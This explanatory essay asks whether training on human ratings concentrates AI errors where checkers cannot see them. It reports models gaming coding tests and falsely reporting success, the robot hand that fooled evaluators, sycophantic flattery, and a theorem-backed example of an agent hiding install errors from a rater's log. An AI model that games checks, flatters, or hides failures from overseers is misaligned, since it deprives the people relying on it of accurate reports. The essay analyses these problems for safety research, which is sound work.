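# Do the errors left in AI models drift toward what human checkers cannot detect?

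## How human checking shapes a model, and what the question asks

Companies that build AI models train them partly on human judgements. People look at a model's outputs and say which they prefer, and the developers adjust the model to produce more of what people preferred. An error counts against an output only if a rater notices it, and an unnoticed error may even raise the rating if it makes the answer read more smoothly. We might therefore expect a model's residual errors, the ones it still makes after training, to be more and more of the kind that people fail to see. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that this happens with AI systems that do safety research, because training for human approval leaves mistakes concentrated where human reviewers are least likely to catch them.

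In an early example from 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. Evaluators watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one that came closer to the goal, and the training rewarded what they favoured. The hand ended up between the camera and the ball, where it only appeared to be grasping. Nobody had programmed it to cheat, and it need not have known it was being watched. The training rewarded movements that looked like grasping, including some that were not. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth. This fix did not change the training method, and it depended on somebody noticing the problem.

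### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The robot hand was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a score for how well it did, and shifts towards actions that score higher. Nobody knows how to write a formula for this score when the task is grasping a ball or answering a question politely, so RLHF gets the score from people. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) sets out the method in three steps.

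People first rate outputs. In the 2017 experiments, contractors compared pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and spent an average of three to five seconds on each pair. For language models, raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, sometimes on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better".

The developers then train a reward model, a second network that predicts the ratings. It assigns each output a score r, and they fit the scores so that this formula matches the choices people made:

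P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B))

Equal scores mean an even chance. If A leads by one point, the rater should choose it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by three points, about 95%. Chess ratings use the same principle to predict who wins from the difference between two players' ratings.

In the last step, the model produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the model towards outputs that score highly. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the model they started with. Most of this step can run without a human present, which saves human labour. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, raters saw less than 1% of what the agents did. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 human judgements, which took one person less than an hour, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of experience.

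In their 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues allowed for rater error by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. Random errors do little lasting harm because they cancel out over enough comparisons. But the robot hand's evaluators made a mistake that anyone looking through that camera would have made, and a reward model cannot distinguish a mistake everyone makes from a preference everyone holds. More raters of the same kind would only have reinforced the mistake.

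The ratings are also a limited guide to whether an answer is true. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, that the chosen answer is often only clearer, safer, or less incorrect than the alternative. Both answers may be wrong, and if they share an error, the comparison cannot penalise it, even when the rater has spotted it. Raters also tend to favour long answers, agreeable answers, and answers that open well, and the model learns these preferences.

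RLHF is still part of training, though no longer all of it, as the account of automatic checks below explains. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the jobs that paid workers do to improve its models. AI systems now supply some of the ratings too. Outsiders do not know what share they supply for the latest models, which matters because the argument about hidden errors depends on who does the checking.

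### Correctness, approval and the reward model's score

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three easily confused senses in which an output can be good.

Developers want a model's outputs to be truly correct. Nobody observes correctness directly, so researchers use a gold label, the best verdict they can get. For questions about long passages of text, Wen and colleagues used the joint answer of three to five readers who had no time limit. For programming problems, they ran each program against a full suite of tests, 34 on average. The readers' joint answers cost too much to collect for every output in a large training run.

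The human verdict is the judgment an ordinary evaluator gives in the time available. In the same study, evaluators had ten minutes to judge a program and three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of some 5,000 tokens, which takes roughly fifteen minutes to read. The reward model's score is an automated approximation of the human verdict, and it is the only one of the three used directly to train the model.

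People checking a model's work misjudge it when they lack time or knowledge, or cannot see the relevant thing, as with the hand and the ball. Their verdicts are also unreliable when they reward something other than accuracy. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their more grandiose ideas. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* traces the fault to too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer explanation, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, the company added that a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks had probably weakened the main signal, which had been limiting the flattery. The episode clearly shows that people can approve of worse answers, but it is a poor example of a hidden error because OpenAI was publicly explaining the problem within about a week.

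The reward model's score can also differ from the human verdict, as an experiment with the video game Pong shows. Christiano and colleagues replaced the human raters with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true score, so the ratings contained no mistakes. They collected all the ratings at the start of training. Some of the resulting agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless identical rallies. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, and the agents pursued that part. Lambert describes the general pattern, over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps climbing while real quality rises, peaks and then falls. In language models, it can produce wordy and confident answers, or strings of rare tokens that score well because of a quirk in the reward model.

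Any reader can reject nonsense strings, so Wen and colleagues worry less about outputs that exploit only the reward model than about those that also get past a person. For programming, they measured how close the three scores are in practice. They built a crude imitation of a human evaluator that approved any program passing the two simplest tests in the suite. Its verdicts correlated with those of real evaluators at 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Two real evaluators correlated with each other at 0.63. The full test suite, the nearest thing to the truth, correlated with the evaluators at only 0.49, so it predicted their approval less well than the two simple tests did.

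### Rewards that need no human rater

For some tasks a machine can do the checking. Tests can check a program, a sum has a known answer, and a proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows. Developers can use these results directly in reinforcement learning, without a human rater or a reward model. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) reports that the standard recipe in 2022 combined human demonstrations with training against a reward model. Training on verifiable rewards got its name in 2024 and became central with the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in January 2025. Several leading models of 2026 combine the skills of specialist models, each trained in its own domain. Most companies combine several reward signals. OpenAI says its rewards take into account correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, among other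 things.

The result of an automatic check doesn't depend on what a person would notice. A false step deep inside a long proof counts against the model as much as one in the first line. Where training relies on such checks, errors have no reason to collect where people miss them, though they may well collect where the check fails to detect them. With a proof checker, there is little room for this, except that the formal statement may not express what its author meant. A test suite leaves more room, since a program can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody included. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' programming study typically wrote two or three simple tests per program, and some wrong programs passed them all.

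Bowkis and colleagues call tasks with clear criteria for success "crisp" and tasks without them "fuzzy". They count writing the code for an experiment as crisp, which seems generous, because code can run without errors and still carry out a different experiment from the one intended. More usefully, they point out that fuzzy tasks need not be hard to judge. People cannot easily define what makes something a picture of a bus, but they recognise one at once and so can provide a good training signal. The problem is with hard-to-check tasks, where human judgement of the result is unreliable even with reasonable effort. An example is deciding how much an experiment on one AI model reveals about the next.

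### Two rates

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 80 of which are correct by the gold label, and a human checker reviews all 100.

| | Checker marks correct | Checker marks wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| Wrong answers | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 83 | 17 | 100 |

The detection rate is the share of wrong answers that the checker marks as wrong, here 12 out of 20, or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the checker marks as correct, here 8 out of 20, or 40%. The two always add up to 100%. "Positive" here means that the checker approved the answer, so a false positive is a missed error, whereas in medicine it is a false alarm. The false alarms here are the 5 correct answers that the checker rejected. They also matter, because a checker who rejected every answer would have a perfect detection rate but be useless.

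In the table, 80 answers were correct and the checker approved 83. The approval count is close to the number of correct answers, but you can't tell from it that the checker missed two in every five errors.

### Three claims

Bowkis and colleagues suggest that errors will resemble those people do not spot, that AI research which has passed human review may contain more errors than human research, and that errors may become harder to spot over time. Any of these worries could be true without the others, and different evidence bears on each.

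One claim is that a larger share of the remaining errors goes unnoticed. If further training cut the 20 wrong answers to 10, and the checker missed 6 of those, the share would rise from 40% to 60%, although the number of missed errors would fall from 8 to 6. This is called the selection effect. Training removes the errors people notice, so unnoticed errors make up more of what remains. This can happen without any individual error becoming harder to see. To test for it, researchers need gold labels and human verdicts on a fair sample of answers, before and after training.

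The claim that the number of unnoticed errors rises is stronger, and more worrying for anyone who relies on the answers. Testing it requires using the same questions both times and counting unnoticed errors per hundred answers. Otherwise, a model will seem to have grown worse when people are only using it more or trusting it with harder work.

The remaining claim, the persuasion effect, is that training makes the same wrong answer more convincing by improving the argument for it instead of correcting it. The detection rate would also fall if training only removed obvious mistakes, so testing for this effect requires holding the error fixed. Wen and colleagues did this by computing the false positive rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. Each question in their reading task had only two options, so a model that was wrong both times had chosen the same wrong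 option, and only its argument could have changed. In the programming task, the error may not have stayed the same, because two wrong programs can be wrong in different ways.

### Obscure facts and hard-to-check answers

Long-tail knowledge, meaning facts that appear rarely in the training data, can be easy to check even though few people know it. People who expect errors to drift out of sight often picture them in these obscure subjects, such as the career of a minor painter or the population of a village, but anyone with a search engine can often find the village's population in seconds. A rater who has only a few seconds, or doesn't want to look it up, will still miss the error, but this is easy to fix.

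Conversely, many claims that are hard to check are not obscure. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, the evaluators had the passage containing the evidence in front of them and still approved many wrong answers. Bowkis and colleagues use the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, to show how a whole field can misjudge a claim that all its members know. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the aether, and looking up more information would not have corrected their mistake. The experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887, and then special relativity in 1905, led the field to give it up.

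A model that does badly on rare facts may never have learned them, and its errors there may be easy for any checker to catch. To show that errors have gathered where checking fails, a study has to measure how well the checkers catch errors as well as how accurate the model is. It also has to record how much time the checkers had, which tools they used, and how well they knew the subject.

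## The case that training pushes errors out of sight

Paul Christiano (2019), who had set out RLHF with colleagues two years earlier, described in *What failure looks like* how this kind of training could go wrong without anyone noticing. His argument starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and those that are hard to measure. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many arguments and keep those that work. This method doesn't work for helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so Christiano expects it to make us much better at persuading Bob than at informing him.

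Some of Christiano's examples go beyond persuasion to concealment. Suppose a city judges its police by the number of complaints and by how safe people say they feel. The police can improve both figures by preventing crime, or by suppressing complaints and hiding their own failures. Both methods can produce the same figures, so with enough trial and error the police will settle on the easier one. Christiano thinks that legislation could eventually succeed in the same way, by "undermining our ability to actually perceive problems". This implies that optimisation will weaken our ways of noticing failure wherever doing so improves the measured results, which is a stronger claim than that some errors slip past people.

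Christiano expects people to cope for a while by noticing when a measure has gone bad and patching it, much as OpenAI's researchers added white lines to the robot hand's scene. Later, he expects the systems to become too complex for anyone to find patches by reasoning, so people will look for those by trial and error too, and judge the results by another measure. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. In the comments under the post, Christiano imagined AI systems trained to bring about outcomes that look acceptable on video, and wrote that when things have gone badly wrong "those videos still look fine".

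None of this requires an AI system that wants to deceive anyone, though the post's second half discusses systems that seek influence for themselves. Christiano's median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Even if they failed, he thought, they would probably prevent the most overt failures, such as AI systems tampering with the cameras, for a long time, because most ways of tampering leave hints along the way that a weaker AI could recognise and penalise. Carl Shulman replied that he doubted a slow slide into illusion would last. He argued that people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to undo the manipulation, and that people without it would soon lose control altogether.

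### Why AI mistakes may be harder to spot than human ones

Christiano was writing about whole societies and had no data. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute apply similar reasoning to a narrower case, in which AI agents do the research needed to make the next, more powerful AI safe. They assume that the agents are not scheming, meaning secretly pursuing a goal of their own. Even honest mistakes would cause trouble if they left the human researchers confident that a dangerous system was safe.

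The first reason they list is optimisation pressure, which leaves the agents' mistakes "concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch". Scientists also learn what referees like, but from far fewer scored attempts than the huge number that shape a model.

Another reason they give for expecting AI errors to be harder to spot than human ones is that agents may make alien mistakes. Reviewers look for the kinds of mistakes they have seen people make. An agent writing a test for scheming might name the file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model being tested. A human researcher is unlikely to do this. The mistake is easy to fix, but a reviewer first has to think of checking the file name. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from very slight clues, so details that no reviewer would check might reveal a test.

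Human reviewers may be unable to follow some arguments, however much time they have. A solution to a hard safety problem might rest on concepts that humans do not have, or on a hunch formed from patterns across vast amounts of data.

Errors in different pieces of AI research may also be correlated. Suppose an agent writes ten papers, each with some evidence that the next model is safe. Ten independent pieces of evidence would make a strong case, but if all ten papers assume the same unproven theory of how models behave, an error in that theory would undermine them all, and together they may be little better than one paper. Agents that share weights, training data and a reward model are likely to share such assumptions. A reader who replied to Bowkis and colleagues on the forum LessWrong compared this with the pricing of credit before 2008. Analysts had estimated how loans would fail together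 from years in which house prices only rose, and although each model looked right by itself, the combined position was catastrophically wrong.

Finally, agents work fast, so they will produce more research and more errors in total, and reviewers with a long queue will spend less time on each item. If agents also come to design the measures people use to judge other research, a flaw in one measure will spread to everything optimised against it.

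Only the argument from optimisation pressure implies that training on human approval makes errors harder for people to detect. A model that had never received a human rating could still make alien mistakes or produce incomprehensible arguments, and too many papers would exhaust reviewers whoever wrote them. So if people miss many AI errors, that alone won't show that training on human approval is the cause.

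The failures that Bowkis and colleagues cite from current models also do not settle whether errors concentrate where checkers cannot detect them, because people caught all of these failures. On coding tasks that are impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. They also cite Ryan Greenblatt's reports of models overselling unfinished work. Bowkis and colleagues concede that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch. Their claim about where errors concentrate is a prediction based on how training works.

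Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he observes that much alignment research looks like normal empirical science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating. Bowkis and colleagues would agree about the record, but they attribute it to repeated experiments, which expose mistakes after scientists have misjudged many individual claims. With a powerful AI system, a mistake may not be exposed until the system is deployed.

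Another reader on LessWrong thought that Bowkis and colleagues worried too much about false confidence. The reader expected people to notice some poor AI work, realise that there is more of it, and trust all of it less, so that millions of AI papers might influence their beliefs only as much as thousands of human ones. The harm would then be mostly wasted effort. This seems partly right, but to discount the work by the right amount, people need some idea of how many errors they have missed, and the errors they noticed are a poor guide to that.

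### The selection effect in numbers

The core of the argument is simple enough to put into a small model. Sort a model's errors into types. Let e be the number of errors of one type per 1,000 answers, and d the detection rate for that type. Suppose that a round of training corrects every error the raters notice and leaves the others alone. The number of errors of that type is then

e × (1 − d)

Suppose a model makes 100 errors per 1,000 answers. Raters catch 90% of the 80 errors that are easy to spot and 10% of the 20 that are hard to spot.

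| | Easy errors | Hard errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 90% | 10% | |
| Errors before training | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Unnoticed before training | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Errors after training | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Unnoticed after training | 0.8 | 16.2 | 17 |

Training removes 72 of the 80 easy errors but only 2 of the 20 hard ones. Of the 26 errors left, 18 are hard, so the hard share rises from 20% to 69%. A person who checks the new answers with the same detection rates as the raters will miss 65% of the errors, up from 26%, although the number missed falls from 26 to 17.

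Under these assumptions, training can't increase the number of unnoticed errors, whatever figures we choose. Before training, e × (1 − d) errors of each type go unnoticed. Training multiplies the number of errors of each type by 1 − d, so e × (1 − d)² go unnoticed afterwards. This is never more than e × (1 − d), because 1 − d is never more than 1.

Let m be the average chance that a checker misses an error, taken over all the errors before training, and let V be the variance of that chance, a measure of how much it differs from error to error. One round of training raises the unnoticed share of errors from m to m + V/m. Here m is 0.26 and V is 0.1024, so the share rises by 0.39, to 0.65. If raters caught every type of error equally often, V would be zero and the share would stay the same, however many errors training removed. The selection effect therefore depends on some errors being much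 harder to catch than others, and the wider the gap, the stronger the effect.

Further rounds continue this trend. After two rounds, 17 errors remain, 95% of them hard. After ten, about 7 remain, practically all hard, and the number a checker would miss has fallen from 26 to 6. The answers would be far more reliable than at the start, but someone who heard only that checkers now miss nine errors in ten might well be alarmed.

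One of the model's important assumptions is that the later checker has the same detection rates as the raters but makes independent mistakes, and so will probably catch an easy error that a rater missed. If everyone misses the same errors, whatever got past the raters will also get past the later checker. All 26 surviving errors then go unnoticed, so the number of unnoticed errors does not fall to 17, but it does not rise above 26 either.

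The model also treats each error separately, whereas real training changes an AI's general habits. Correcting an easy error may also correct a hard one with the same cause, which would make hard errors fall faster than in the table. Training may also create errors. If a rater rejects a correct answer because it looks wrong, the AI may learn to replace it with a worse one. Lastly, the model holds the questions fixed. If people respond to better answers by asking harder questions or checking less, that alone can increase the number of unnoticed errors.

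### The faults left in tested software

Software engineers have good data on a similar process. In a 1984 study, Ed Adams examined every failure report over several years for nine of IBM's most widely used products and traced each failure to its origin. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control*, sorted his data by how often each fault would cause a failure in use. The most frequent faults would cause one about every 19 months, and the rarest about every 5,000 years.

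Most of the faults caused failures very rarely. The two rarest classes, with average waits of 1,580 and 5,000 years for a failure, accounted for 61.6% of the fixes but only 2.9% of the failures that a typical user would see. The two most frequent classes accounted for 1.4% of the fixes and 53.7% of the failures. The pattern was nearly the same in all nine products.

Suppose 50 customers each use a program for one year, for a total of 50 years of use, and failures come at random. A fault that causes a failure once every 19 months of use, on average, is almost certain to appear in that time. One that causes a failure once every 5,000 years has about a 1% chance of appearing. If programmers fix every fault that appears, they will remove nearly all the frequent faults but leave about 99% of the rarest. The formula e × (1 − d) applies here too, with the detection rate set by how often a fault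 causes a failure.

The IBM figures fit the claim that hard-to-find errors come to dominate what is left. They also suggest that this may not matter much, since nearly two thirds of the faults caused hardly any failures. That reassurance doesn't carry over easily to AI. A rare software fault is hard to find because it seldom causes a failure, so the faults that testers miss also do the least harm. But an AI's error can be frequent and still hard to find. A model that regularly misreads what an experiment implies might repeat the mistake every day to readers who never notice it. The comparison works better for obscure facts, such as the population of a small village, because a model can only get these wrong when somebody asks.

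According to Cobb and Mills, Adams also found that most failures came from faults introduced during attempts to fix other failures, so corrections can add errors of their own. Cobb and Mills had a reason to favor this finding, because they were promoting a method of writing software with fewer faults in the first place. The data also cover only faults that users ran into and reported, so the proportion of rare faults was probably even higher.

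### When training disguises errors instead of correcting them

An AI model may learn to persuade checkers by arguing more fluently for a wrong answer, leaving out the step that gave the error away, or sounding more certain. Wen and colleagues test experimentally whether this happens. The selection model can show how large this persuasion effect would have to be for the number of unnoticed errors to rise.

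There is some reason to expect training to push errors out of sight. A model may have to learn a thousand different things to correct errors about a thousand different facts, while a more convincing manner can raise the ratings of all thousand answers at once. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) makes a similar point about systematic errors in feedback. If raters repeatedly make the same mistake, a simple habit that exploits it, such as flattery, improves the model's results over a large part of its training, so the model is more likely to learn that habit. No such habit exploits raters' random mistakes. The effect has limits, though, since a stronger model trained on a weaker model's judgements avoids some of the weaker model's errors, but not all.

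In the example, training removed 74 errors, 72 easy and 2 hard. Suppose now that it corrected only some of these and disguised a fraction f of them, so that checkers catch a disguised error 10% of the time. The answers then contain another 74 × f errors, and checkers miss 90% of them. The number of unnoticed errors after training becomes

17 + 0.9 × 74 × f = 17 + 66.6 × f

Before training it was 26. The number has risen if f is greater than about 13.5%, or 10 of the 74 errors (66.6 × f > 9).

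The threshold is low because checkers would have caught most of the errors that training removed. On average, they would have missed each of the 74 only about 12% of the time, so removing one does little to reduce the number of undetected errors. A disguised error gets past them 90% of the time, so adding one cancels the gain from removing about seven of the original errors.

At this break-even point, the model makes 36 errors per 1,000 answers instead of 100. Checkers notice 10 of them, down from 74, and still miss 26. If training disguises a quarter of the 74, checkers will notice only 11 errors, but the number they miss will grow from 26 to about 34. Developers who judged progress by the errors people reported would see a large improvement in both cases.

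The 13.5% threshold is specific to this example. If checkers still caught half of the disguised errors, f would have to exceed 24%. If the raters had caught only half of the easy errors to begin with, f would have to exceed about 58%, because correcting errors would then prevent many more misses. Disguising errors therefore does the most harm, relative to the benefit of correcting them, where checking used to work well.

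### Raters who see only part of what happened

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove that under certain conditions training on ratings must favour the wrong behaviour. They study partial observability, where a rater cannot see everything the AI did. The robot hand in front of the ball is a simple example. A more modern one is an AI agent that works on a computer for an hour and leaves a short log.

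Lang and colleagues define the true value of a complete course of events as the value the rater would give it if they could see it all. The rater sees only part of it, so they judge by the average value of what might have happened, weighted by how likely each possibility seems. Lang and colleagues show that ordinary RLHF, given unlimited comparisons, trains the agent to maximise this apparent value.

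Call a way of behaving a policy. Let J be the average true value of a policy, and J_obs its average apparent value. Let E⁺ be its overestimation error, the average amount by which the rater overrates what happened, counting zero in cases where they don't overrate it. Let E⁻ be its underestimation error, the same thing for underrating. The gap between appearance and truth is then

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

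Lang and colleagues define two faults by comparing a policy with a reference policy, which in their main result is the policy with the highest true value. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its overestimation error and apparent value are both higher than the reference's. It shows overjustification if its underestimation error and true value are both lower than the reference's. In the second case, the agent gives the rater a more accurate picture but loses true value by doing so. Their example is a PhD student who meets an advisor for an hour each week. The student could report last week's work in fifteen minutes but spends the whole hour on it, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

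The theorem has two conditions. First, what happened must fully determine what the rater sees. Second, the truly best policy must not be among the best-looking ones, and the best-looking policy must not be among the truly best. If both conditions hold, the best-looking policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both.

The proof is short. The best-looking policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best one, so J_obs − J, which equals E⁺ − E⁻, is larger. E⁺ must therefore be higher, E⁻ lower, or both. A higher E⁺ together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a lower E⁻ together with the lower J is overjustification.

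In the main example, an agent installs a graphics driver and may then try to install CUDA, another package, which sometimes fails to install. The rater reads the log, but the agent can add a few characters to its command to discard any error messages. Installing only the driver is worth 1, and installing CUDA as well brings the total to 11. If CUDA fails and the log shows it, the total is −4. If the agent hides the failure, the total is −4 − r, where r is how much more the rater dislikes a hidden failure than a visible one.

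If a log lists only the driver, the agent may have stopped there, or it may have tried CUDA, failed and hidden the errors. A rater who thinks the chance of a hidden failure is p values such a log at 1 − p × (5 + r), and values an open failure at −4. Hiding a failure therefore earns a better rating whenever p is less than 5/(5 + r). If r is 5, this is true for any rater who thinks the chance of a hidden failure is below 50%.

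Suppose that r is 5, CUDA installs successfully half the time, and the rater's suspicion is 20%.

| What the agent does | True average value | Apparent average value |
|---|---|---|
| Tries CUDA and lets errors show | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 1 | 5 |
| Stops after the driver | 1 | −1 |

The policy that makes an honest attempt is actually the best one, but training on human ratings selects the policy that hides its errors. This is called deceptive inflation, and it can happen without the agent intending to deceive.

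Telling raters to be more suspicious can replace deceptive inflation with overjustification. Suppose the rater's suspicion is raised to 80% and CUDA installs only one time in five. The agent should then stop after installing the driver, which is worth 1, because an open attempt to install CUDA is worth −1 on average. But a short log looks like a cover-up to this rater, who scores it −7. Training will therefore favour the open attempt, even though it usually fails, because the agent has no other way to show that it is hiding nothing.

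Lang and colleagues ran the CUDA example on a computer with a simulated rater, and the agent switched from hiding errors to showing them exactly where the theory predicted. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the underlying result. A worse policy can look best only if the rater overrates it more than the better policy, by enough to make up for the true value it loses. In the table, hiding errors loses 2.5 points of true value but gains 4 points of overrating, so the rater scores it higher. Honest work should get the higher score where misleading the rater is difficult and doing the job properly is easy.

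The theory can also describe ordinary right and wrong answers. If a correct answer has the value 1 and a wrong one 0, and the rater simply approves or rejects each answer, then the overestimation error is the number of unnoticed errors per answer. Deceptive inflation then means that the trained model leaves more unnoticed errors than the best possible model would. The theorem doesn't compare the trained model with the model before training, so a model could show deceptive inflation and still leave fewer unnoticed errors than it did before. It could also satisfy the theorem through overjustification alone, which doesn't require hiding errors.

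Another reason for caution is that the theorem describes the end point of training with unlimited ratings from a single consistent rater, and Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't compute averages over everything that might have happened. The theorem also applies to raters who cannot see everything, whereas many raters can see everything but fail to understand it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) extends the theory to these cases. Its example is a rater who has a complete attempt at a mathematical proof but cannot tell whether it is correct.

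Lang and Forré also develop a possible remedy, which is to treat each rating as a judgment of what the rater believed had happened. If a rater approves of the robot hand because they think it has grasped the ball, developers can infer that the rater values grasping and reward real grasping from then on. Lang and colleagues had already tried a version of this in four simulated cases. Ordinary training found the best policy in none of them, while training that took account of the rater's beliefs found it in three. In the fourth, the ratings fitted more than one account of what the rater valued, and knowing the rater's exact beliefs was not enough to determine which was right. The program was given those beliefs in these tests, but nobody has such a precise description of a real person's beliefs. Lang and Forré's preliminary proposal is to build a substitute from the internal representations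 of a large AI model.

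## The case that errors come from missing knowledge and will keep falling

Every new model makes many errors before anyone has rated its output, so training on human ratings cannot have caused them. That training, called RLHF, comes after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a vast collection of text. The base model that pretraining produces already gets obscure facts wrong. If these errors come from missing knowledge, better checking is not the main fix, and we can hope to see fewer of them as models look more things up or admit that they don't know.

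A second reason for hope is that training may improve answers nobody checked. A model might learn from its raters to get things right in general, including on questions the raters can't judge.

### Facts that follow no pattern

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, argue that a base model that predicts text well must hallucinate, meaning state plausible falsehoods. People often post about what they had for lunch and where, so a good predictor treats such posts as likely. But no rule determines who ate a tuna sandwich last Tuesday, so a new post of this kind written by the model will almost certainly be false. They call such facts arbitrary. Other facts are systematic, such as 572 being less than 120,523. A model can work these out from a rule, and the argument gives no reason for a model to get them wrong.

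Birthdays are arbitrary too. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthdays appear only once. We can estimate how often a new statement will be about somebody new by removing one statement at random and checking whether the other 999 give the same person's birthday. They will not in 200 cases out of 1,000, so about 20% of new statements will be about people whose birthdays do not appear in the training text. This method of estimation goes back to Alan Turing.

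A base model imitates its training text, so about 20% of the birthdays it gives will be for people whose birthdays the text leaves out. It can only guess these dates, and 364 of the 365 possible guesses are wrong, so it will get about 20% of birthdays wrong. These errors need not be about the people who appear once in the text, since their number only indicates how many others are left out.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a version of this for models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%,

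error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose question appears with an answer exactly once, and W is the number of possible wrong answers (the smallest number, if it varies between questions). The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she forecasts a 30% chance of rain.

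With 100 million examples about birthdays, an s of 20% and a perfectly calibrated model, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 20% − 0.5% − 1.5%, or 18%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model has an error rate of only about 20% in this case, so the minimum is nearly exact. With only 1,000 examples, the third term is more than 200%, so the formula sets no minimum error rate.

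The theorem assumes that the correct answers are random and unrelated to each other, that the training text contains no mistakes, and that people later ask the same sorts of questions. Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors if the text is unreliable or the questions are unfamiliar. The assumption about calibration matters most here, because pretraining tends to make a model well calibrated and later training can undo this. If a base model gave its likelier statements too much probability overall, shifting some of it elsewhere would improve its predictions, which pretraining rewards. Reinforcement learning doesn't push a model toward calibration in this way. Once δ, the measure of miscalibration, is large, the theorem no longer sets a minimum error rate. For example, a model that answered from a fixed database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

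We shouldn't take the 20% too literally either. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested how hallucination depends on calibration and on facts that appear only once in the training text. The size of the effect varied so much between models and datasets that the paper draws conclusions only about its direction. *Innovation* (2026) separates the claim that a calibrated model must hallucinate from the claim about how often it does. It also shows that Kalai and Vempala's original bound becomes uninformative once the training text is large enough, unless we make an extra assumption about the probabilities of facts.

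The theory explains where obscure errors come from better than it explains why they should decline. More text may not help much. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, a constant share of items appears only once, however large the collection grows. Errors with other causes look easier to remove. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in steps, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Kalai and colleagues attribute the miscount to a poor model rather than a missing fact, and their explanation applies whether or not a rater noticed the error.

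### Why guessing survives further training

After pretraining, developers could in principle teach a model to say "I don't know" whenever it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess because of how they are usually graded. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right, even the 1 in 365 chance of a random birthday, therefore scores higher on average than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

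Kalai and his co-authors asked DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different date in each of three attempts, and none was in the autumn, when his birthday is.

Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. If a model is 80% sure, its expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point, so it should say "I don't know", which scores 0. If it is 95% sure, its expected score is half a point, so it should answer. In general, the expected score from answering is positive exactly when the model's confidence is above the target. Many exams have used penalties of this kind, including earlier versions of the American SAT.

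This explanation doesn't depend on anyone missing an error. A test with a perfect answer key would catch every wrong birthday but still score it no lower than a blank, so such errors survive even when they are detected. At least for facts with short, known answers, this is an alternative to the idea that errors survive because checkers miss them.

Kalai and colleagues show that the grading rewards guessing, but not how much of the guessing in today's models results from it. Fallible checking could also add to the effect. A wrong but specific date looks more helpful than "sometime in autumn", and a rater who doesn't look it up may well prefer it. Kalai and colleagues mention that several of the benchmarks use language models as graders, which occasionally accept a bluff. Access to a search engine doesn't remove the problem either, because the grading still rewards guessing when the search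 finds nothing.

### Learning more than the raters know

The other hopeful argument is that a model trained on imperfect ratings may learn to do better than its raters, because their random slips follow no simple rule for it to learn. It can still pick up the mistakes they make regularly.

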